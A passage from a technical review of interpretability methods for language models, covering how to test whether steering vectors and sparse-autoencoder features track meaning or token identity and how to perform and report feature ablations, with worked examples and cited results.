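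A vector that follows the meaning may still only push every answer towards "expected". Gao and colleagues checked whether steering helped the models correctly rank the two scenarios in a pair, for example by placing the chef above the engineer. Compared with random vectors, the original vector lowered accuracy by 1.48 percentage points and the balanced one by 0.43.

Yuan and Vlachos (2026), in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, examined this kind of push in Llama-3.2-1B, which never recognised contradictions in their test. A vector built from the model's correct and incorrect answers appeared to fix this, but it also made the model answer "contradiction" to entailment questions, lowering its accuracy on them from 99.6% to 40.4%. Adding a constant to that label's score gave the same accuracy as the vector on three other benchmarks.

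They write that no steering strength restores contradictions without damaging entailments, but their table lists perfect accuracy on the full benchmark at strengths from 0.25 to 1. The damage they report is at 1.5. Their test also can't separate the token "contradiction" from its meaning, because steering towards either would produce the same errors.

### The same test for an SAE direction

Answer labels can't change an SAE's decoder directions, but they can influence which feature one selects and how strongly one steers with it. For a feature labelled "socially expected behaviour", the test could run as follows:

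1. Select the feature and tune the steering strength on training questions where C means "expected". Then freeze the direction, layer, position and strength.
2. Check that the unsteered model knows what each identifier means in every version of the prompt.
3. Run the 108 conditions on new questions. Add the direction to the original activation, so that errors in the SAE's reconstruction don't affect the answers.
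4. Average over all assignments and row orders, and subtract the average effect of the random controls.

A single feature has a target but no opposite, so each measure has to compare one identifier with the other two:

semantic-label effect = Δs(identifier that now means "expected") − average Δs of the other two

extraction-index effect = Δs(C, Z or 3) − average Δs of the other two

The possible explanations then predict different results.

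| What the direction promotes | Semantic-label effect | Index effect with A/B/C | Index effect with X/Y/Z and 1/2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The meaning "expected" | positive | near zero | near zero |
| The token "C" | near zero | positive | near zero |
| The third option in any set | near zero | positive | positive |
| None of these | near zero | near zero | near zero |

A positive semantic effect could still depend on token identity, because the word "expected" appears in the answer list and the direction might make the model choose whichever option contains it. Replacing that wording with "what people should do here" would test this. If the effect remained, it would depend on more than the word "expected".

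The random controls should include random vectors and the decoder directions of other features that are active about as often as the steered one, all scaled to the same length. It would also help to test a range of strengths, as *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) does for features and matched random directions.

Two further controls show whether the test can detect each kind of vector. The difference between the output-matrix columns for C and A should follow the index, as it did for Gao and colleagues, and a balanced CAA vector should follow the meaning. A vector can follow the meaning only if later layers look up which letter currently means "expected", and there are no later layers to do this when the vector is added at the last one. A feature's failure to follow the meaning is therefore informative only at layers where the balanced vector succeeds.

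No published study seems to have run this full test on SAE directions. *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* comes close, since it steers and ablates SAE features in multiple-choice questions and also changes the prompt format. The shuffled-label control for CorrSteer, described earlier, changed which answers counted as correct but did not change which letter stood for which answer.

In *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026) reassigned the answer letters in a study of SAE features, but only for unsteered models. They gave Gemma 3 and Qwen3 models 60 medical cases, each with four recommendations, and tried all 23 other assignments of letters. The models' choices followed the content of the recommendations far more than chance would predict. In a separate experiment with the original letters, ablating features linked to the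 answer format in the smallest model and steering it along the format direction changed at most 2 of its 60 answers.

Their SAE results affect where to add the direction. The medical features they identified were active on the case description but inactive at the token where the model chose a letter. At that token, features that peaked on the answer instructions accounted for over 91% of the direct effect on the letter scores in the Gemma models. Selecting features by their activity there would therefore tend to find features for the answer format. A feature for the medical content should also be tested at the case description, where it is normally active and which comes before the answer options.

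## How to ablate a learned feature direction

Steering makes a feature stronger than usual, so it can't show whether the model relies on that feature in ordinary text. To test this, researchers ablate the feature (remove it from the activations), run the remaining layers and measure how the output changes. Several operations are called ablation, and they don't all remove the same thing.

### Four operations and what they remove

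An activation is the SAE's reconstruction plus an error term e, the part that the SAE fails to capture:

x = b_dec + Σ z_j f_j + e

The simplest ablation subtracts the feature's contribution:

x′ = x − z_i f_i

All other features and e stay the same. Where the feature is inactive, nothing changes. Cho and colleagues use this form, as do Guo, Li and Chen (2026) in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) subtracts a set of features at once and compares the result with that of subtracting random sets of the same size. Subtraction assumes that z_i correctly measures how much of the feature is present. An SAE trained with a penalty on activity tends to underestimate this amount because of the shrinkage described earlier, so some of the feature may remain.

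Another option is to set z_i to zero and pass on the edited reconstruction:

x′ = b_dec + Σ_{j≠i} z_j f_j = x − z_i f_i − e

As with steering through a reconstruction, this also removes the error term e, and losing e could change the output more than losing one feature does. The right comparison is therefore with the unedited reconstruction rather than the original model. Even then, both versions lack e, so the feature may affect their output more or less than it affects the intact model's.

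One can also replace the activation with a reference value r:

x′ = x + (r − z_i) f_i

In mean ablation, r is the feature's average activation. For an SAE feature that is inactive on most tokens, the average over all tokens is close to zero, so the result is nearly the same as subtraction. The average over only the tokens where the feature is active is much larger, so researchers should state which average they used.

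In activation patching, r comes from another prompt. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) recommends this for most purposes because it changes only what differs between the prompts. Replacing activations from "The Colosseum is in" with those from "The Louvre is in" changes the landmark but keeps the question about location. One could also copy a feature's value at "bank" in a sentence about a river to "bank" in a sentence about savings. If the two values are the same, the patch does nothing, and the feature does not distinguish the senses in those sentences.

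Finally, projection removes everything that lies along the feature's direction:

x′ = x − (x · f_i) f_i / ‖f_i‖²

Projection doesn't need an encoder, so it also works for vectors without one, such as those from CAA. It assumes that the whole component of x along f_i comes from feature i, which is true only if all other contributions to x are orthogonal to f_i.

A two-dimensional example shows the difference. Let f₁ = (1, 0) and f₂ = (0.6, 0.8). The aim is to remove f₁ from x = 2f₁ + 5f₂ = (5, 4), which has no error term. The example uses an invented mean activation of 0.5.

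| Operation | Result | Component along f₂ |
|---|---|---|
| None | (5, 4) | 6.2 |
| Subtraction | (3, 4) | 5 |
| Replacement with a mean of 0.5 | (3.5, 4) | 5.3 |
| Projection | (0, 4) | 3.2 |

The component along f₂ starts at 6.2 rather than 5 because f₁ points partly in the same direction. Subtraction leaves 5f₂. Projection also removes the part of 5f₂ that lies along f₁, so the component along f₂ is 3.2 instead of 5. The result equals −3f₁ + 5f₂, but no SAE feature can have an activation of −3. Projection would also change a token where f₁ was inactive, turning 5f₂ = (3, 4) into (0, 4).

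Suppose f₁ tracks the token "bank" and f₂ tracks finance. Projecting out f₁ would weaken the finance feature too, and the model might then do worse on questions about loans. Someone could wrongly conclude that the token feature carried the financial meaning.

### How large the change is, and where to make it

Zero is not a neutral value for most parts of a model, since a neuron or an attention head may never output zero on real text. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, describes zero ablation as out of distribution by construction. Zero is the usual value for an SAE feature, but setting a feature to zero can still create an unusual combination. If a feature fires on every occurrence of "bank", the model never normally receives an activation that has everything else about "bank" without that feature. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation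 Patching in Language Models*, found that the choice of method could change the conclusions, and they suspect that unusual activations make some methods unreliable.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put the usual ablations on one scale. They take a pair of prompts, such as a true statement and a false one, and record a neuron's activation on each. If m is the midpoint of the two values and Δ is the second minus the first, then setting the neuron to v during the first prompt gives a dose of

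λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

λ is 1 at the original value, 0 at the midpoint between the two prompts' values, and −1 at the other prompt's value. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a neuron has an activation of 8 on the true statement and 2 on the false one. Setting the activation of 8 to zero gives λ = −1.67, well past the neuron's value on the false statement. Setting it to a dataset mean of 4 gives λ = −0.33. If the activation on the false statement were 0, zeroing would give exactly −1. The same operation can therefore be a mild change on one prompt and an extreme one on another.

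One can vary how much of an SAE feature is removed by subtracting k z_i f_i for several values of k between 0 and 1. An effect that appears only at k = 1 is more suspect than one that grows steadily with k.

The choice of token positions also affects the result. Guo and colleagues ablated features in GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama-3.1-8B at every position except the first. They compared the results with predictions from a linear probe that used only the feature's activity at the final position. In GPT-2 and the Gemma models, the probe predicted almost no effect for about a third of the feature-task pairs, although the model's gradients predicted a noticeable one. Almost all of these features never fired at the final position, so ablating them only there would have changed nothing and made them look irrelevant.

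A larger edit can have a smaller effect. Gemma-2-9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the top feature in a statistical ranking barely changed this probability, while removing the 23rd feature raised it to 0.403, even though the edit for the top feature was four times larger. Guo and colleagues chose this example after seeing the overall results, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

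### When later layers compensate

If an ablation has little effect, the model may have made up for the loss. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that removing one attention layer can cause another layer to compensate. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured this for single attention heads on ordinary text:

self-repair = change in the correct token's score − change in the head's direct effect

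The direct effect is what the head adds to that score without going through later layers. In the paper's example, a head adds 0.5, but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, so the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. The same calculation is possible for an SAE feature, because its direct effect is roughly z_i times its logit lens score for the token.

Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in several model families, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the score ended up higher than before the ablation. Part of the repair, perhaps about 30% by their estimate, came from the final normalisation step. Removing a head often shortens the residual-stream vector, and normalisation then scales up what remains.

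Ahmad and colleagues argue that the compensating parts are already active before the ablation. In four models that judged statements true or false, one or two neurons carried just over half of the total effect on the answer, while other neurons opposed them. When the researchers weakened the main signal, the opposition weakened too. Of the 81 later directions tested, 68 responded roughly in proportion to the size of the intervention, and 52 of those opposed the main signal. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked, far less than Rushing and Nanda's estimate, but the two studies examined different components and tasks.

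None of these studies ablated SAE features, but a feature's contribution passes through the same later layers. One way to check for compensation is to run the ablation twice, once normally and once with the outputs of later layers held at their original values. If the token's score falls much more in the second run, later layers were compensating.

### Concepts spread over several features

Other features in the same SAE can also compensate for the ablated one. In feature splitting, an SAE uses several features for one concept. For example, "bank" might have one feature for news reports and another for contracts. Ablating the news feature would have no effect on contracts, so an average over all texts would understate its effect on news.

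If both features fire at once, either one may be enough to keep the model's answer the same. Suppose each adds 2 to the score of "loan", which leads the next-best word by 3 (invented numbers). Removing one feature leaves "loan" ahead by 1, so the answer doesn't change. Removing both puts it behind by 1. Someone who measured only accuracy would conclude that neither feature mattered on its own, even though removing either one shrinks the gap between the two scores by 2. Heimersheim and Nanda trust this gap, the logit difference, more than other measures. They point out that adding 2 to a score can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

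Feature absorption causes a different error. For example, a general direction s might represent "starts with s" and a direction w the word "short", where s and w are perpendicular and have length 1. If the activation at "short" is s + w, an SAE can reconstruct it with two features that each have an activation of 1, or with one combined feature in the direction (s + w)/√2 that has an activation of 1.41. The training penalty is lower for the combined feature because the total activation is smaller. The general feature then fires on other words that start with s but not on "short".

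Removing the general first-letter feature has no effect at "short", even if the model uses the first letter there. Removing the feature that combines the word with its first letter takes away both. The same could happen if a "bank" feature absorbed a finance feature. Ablating the finance feature would then suggest that the model doesn't use the financial meaning at "bank", while ablating the "bank" feature would make a word detector appear to carry that meaning. A warning sign is strong overlap between the decoder directions of the specific and general features, which here have a cosine similarity of 0.71. Removing each feature alone and then both together would help separate their effects.

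### Ablating groups of features

In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) ablated related features together. In Gemma 2 2B, they linked features in neighbouring layers if their activations across a prompt had a correlation above 0.9. They dropped features that fire on more than 1% of tokens in general text and treated each remaining connected group as a unit. They ablated groups using edited reconstructions.

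When prompted for China's capital, the model gave "Beijing" a probability of 97%. Without the China group, its top answers were Madrid (39%), Warsaw (10%) and Rome (9.5%). Without the group for capital cities, the top answers included "the", "China" and "Beijing", none above 12%. Deng and colleagues chose these groups by looking for such changes, so the examples alone are weak evidence.

The steering test is stronger because it used differently worded prompts. When Deng and colleagues removed one country's group of features and amplified another's, the model answered for the second country in 96% of cases. The rate was 83% when they used only the most influential feature for each country. They conclude that the model represents concepts across many features.

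Larger groups can also cause more general damage. Removing the groups for countries and their facts left accuracy at 93% to 100% on all three of the study's tasks. Removing the groups for verbs lowered it to between 63% and 73%, even on questions about countries. The comparison doesn't include random groups of the same size, so it doesn't show how much of this damage comes just from removing that many features.

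A group of features may represent spelling rather than meaning. When Deng and colleagues steered the model towards the past tense of "sink", it sometimes wrote "sought" or "slid". They suggest that the features they had assigned to "sink" might represent words that begin with s.

### What happens when single-token features are removed

Cho and colleagues ran the largest set of ablations of this kind, removing single-token features from six models. They subtracted each feature's contribution wherever it was active in 4,096 passages of web text and recorded the change in its token's score. They compared these changes with the effect of removing random features from the same SAE whose average activation was within a factor of two of the original feature's. In 178 of 208 layer conditions, removing single-token features lowered the score significantly more than removing random ones, after correction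 for the number of tests.

The 208 conditions come from seven combinations of model and SAE family. The recovery column gives the share of features whose token stayed within twice its original logit-lens rank.

| Model | SAE family | Layers with a significant fall | Median change in score | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | GemmaScope | 26 of 26 | −0.0024 | 71% |
| Gemma-2-2B | BatchTopK | 24 of 25 | −0.0050 | 68% |
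| Gemma-2-9B | GemmaScope | 42 of 42 | −0.0055 | 62% |
| Gemma-3-1B | GemmaScope | 9 of 26 | −0.0030 | 91% |
| Gemma-3-1B | BatchTopK | 18 of 25 | −0.0270 | 68% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | LlamaScope | 31 of 32 | −0.3744 | 98% |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | LlamaScope | 28 of 32 | −0.0031 | 96% |

Most of the effects are tiny. A change of −0.0024 lowers the token's odds by about a quarter of one percent. The averages are larger because some features have much larger effects than others, especially in later layers. In Gemma-2-2B with GemmaScope, the average change was −0.020 in the first quarter of the layers and −0.262 in the last. In Llama-3.1-8B, however, the largest average change (−1.83) was in layer 1.

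The effect also depended on the type of word. Cho and colleagues counted a feature as damaging if removing it changed the score by more than 0.1.

| Type of word | Average change in score | Damaging features |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers | −0.522 | 58% |
| Function words | −0.220 | 38% |
| Proper nouns | −0.070 | 13% |
| Content nouns | −0.063 | 13% |
| Abbreviations | −0.033 | 9% |

These figures combine all six models, so some of the differences between feature types could come from the models or layers where each type is most common.

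A feature for "triangle" fires mainly at the token "triangle", so the measured score mostly reflects how likely the model is to write "triangle" again immediately afterwards. It doesn't show whether the model can still use the word. Testing whether the model needs the feature to understand the word would require measuring a later prediction that depends on the word's meaning, such as the number of sides.

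The controls may also have been too weak. Cho and colleagues measured them at the positions where the single-token feature was active. A random feature is often inactive there, and subtracting an inactive feature does nothing, which could explain why the median change for controls was almost zero. Liu and Deng avoided this problem by using comparison features that fired at the same position as the feature under test.

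Cho and colleagues selected single-token features by how closely their decoder directions match a token's embedding, so another control removed the other features that pointed most nearly towards the same tokens, although these matched much less closely. In layer 1 of Llama-3.1-8B, removing the single-token features changed the score by −1.91 on average, and removing the other features changed it by −1.32. Much of the effect in that layer may therefore come from removing any direction that points roughly towards the token.

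### Why a result may not carry over to another SAE

Cho and colleagues measure recovery at the layer of the ablation, before any later layer can respond, so the word "recovery" is misleading. A token that fell from rank 1,000 to rank 2,000 would still count as recovered. They interpret the 96% to 98% recovery under LlamaScope as redundancy, meaning that other features make up for the missing one. But Llama-3.1-8B has both the highest recovery and by far the largest median fall in the final score, so high recovery doesn't mean that the model can do without the feature.

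The comparison also can't separate the effect of the SAE family from that of the model, because Cho and colleagues tested LlamaScope only on Llama-3.1-8B and a DeepSeek model of the same design, and the other families only on Gemma and GPT-2. Only GemmaScope and BatchTopK share a base model, although the abstract describes the contrast as being on the same base model.

GemmaScope and BatchTopK SAEs give different results on the same model. In layer 22 of Gemma-2-2B, removing the feature for the token "al" lowered the token's score by 0.38 with GemmaScope and by 2.72 with BatchTopK. Across 627 matched pairs of features, BatchTopK features had a somewhat larger effect on the token's rank. Cho and colleagues also compared SAEs of equal width in one layer and found that JumpReLU features had a larger effect than TopK features. They conclude that the activation function alone doesn't explain the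 differences between families. Width, training data and other details of training may also contribute.

The effect of ablation also depends on the number of active features. In layer 1 of Gemma-2-2B, the average change was −0.152 for a TopK SAE with 25 active features per token and −0.036 for one with 100. A likely reason is that an SAE with more active features can divide the information about a token among them, so removing one has less effect. The language model is the same in both cases, so the size of the loss depends partly on how the SAE divides the activation.

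Even the random starting point of training can change the result. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, trained SAEs from different starting points on the same layers of image models. Li matched each feature with a partner in another SAE and removed each in turn. The removal counted as carrying over if

Σ ‖second effect − first effect‖² / Σ ‖first effect‖² ≤ 0.25

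A pair could therefore pass even if the second effect differed from the first by up to half the size of the first. Depending on the model, layer and SAE width, 12% to 70% of pairs passed, compared with none when Li shuffled the partners. The figures may be different for language models, but a similar check would be easy to run on them.

### Testing for meaning with an ablation

An ablation can separate meaning from token identity if one measures the loss on other words as well as on the target. For a feature that seems to represent banks, the test could use four sets of prompts, where the correct next word is "bank", a synonym such as "lender", a translation of "bank" into a language with a different script, or an unrelated word. One would remove the feature wherever it fires in the prompt, record how much the log-probability of the correct word falls, and subtract the average fall caused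 by removing matched random features.

| "Bank" | Synonyms | Translations | Unrelated words | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.03 | The feature supports one token |
| 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.05 | 0.03 | It supports a group of English words |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.03 | It supports the meaning |
| 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.74 | Removing it damages the model in general |

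Each word needs its own prompts. If "bank" and "lender" both fit the same place in a sentence, making "bank" less likely can make "lender" more likely, which would hide any drop the ablation causes in the probability of "lender". The target words should also have similar probabilities before ablation, because the probability of a word the model is almost certain of changes little at first.

One should also report how strongly the feature fires on each set of prompts. If it is inactive on the translated prompts, subtracting it has no effect, and the ablation adds nothing to a test of what makes the feature fire. If it is active but removing it still makes no difference, other features or later layers may be compensating.

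The word-translation experiment by Deng and colleagues comes closest to this. When they removed the features for "love" from a prompt asking for its Spanish translation, "Amor", which had a probability of 41%, dropped out of the top five answers, and several of the new top answers were other Spanish words. When they removed the features for Spanish instead, the most likely answer was "Love" (42%). The same group of "love" features supported the right answer in Spanish, French and German.

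But the prompt always contained the English word "love", and the groups for words began in the first layer, where token identity is prominent. Removing features for the token "love" would also leave the model unable to translate it. To test this, one could remove the same features while the model translates "affection", or translates "amor" into French. If the answers got worse on these prompts too, the features would represent more than the token "love".

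### Combining ablation with steering

Ablation tests whether a feature is necessary for something the model already does, while steering tests whether adding the feature is sufficient to make the model do it. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither result implies the other. In their made-up example, a model writes "Prize" only after detecting both "Nobel" and "Peace", so each word is necessary but neither is sufficient. If the model needed only one of two signals, each would be sufficient and neither would be necessary.

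| Removing the feature weakens the behaviour | Adding it produces the behaviour | Possible explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The model relies on the feature, and the feature can cause the behaviour in the contexts tested. |
| Yes | No | The feature works only together with others, the steering used the wrong strength or position, or the ablation caused general damage. |
| No | Yes | Other features or later layers compensate, or steering affects the model in a way that the feature normally doesn't. |
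| No | No | The feature may play no part in the behaviour, or it may be one small part of a split concept. |

Steering is weaker evidence of sufficiency when it pushes a feature far above its natural range. Patching in the feature's value from a real prompt is a better test, because the model normally handles activations of that size.

Positive results in both experiments don't show whether a feature represents meaning or token identity, because a feature for the token "bank" could produce them. The test words have to vary in each experiment.

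### What to report

- Operation: give the formula, say whether the error term stays in, and name the baseline.
- Positions: say whether the ablation covers every token where the feature fires or only some of them.
- Layer: name the layer and, if possible, repeat the test at others, since the effects of early and late features can differ greatly.
- SAE family: give the width, activation function and number of active features, and repeat the test with a second SAE for the same model.
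- Matched random features: use several that fire at the same positions, and make the edits the same size. In the robot simulations described earlier, equal activation values led to edits of very different sizes.
- Dose: report the size of the edit relative to the feature's normal range, with results at several strengths.
- General damage: measure the loss on unrelated text and tasks.
- Number of features tried: with 1,000 features and a 5% significance threshold, about 50 would pass by chance.
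- Held-out prompts: choose the features and settings on one set of prompts, and report the results on another.
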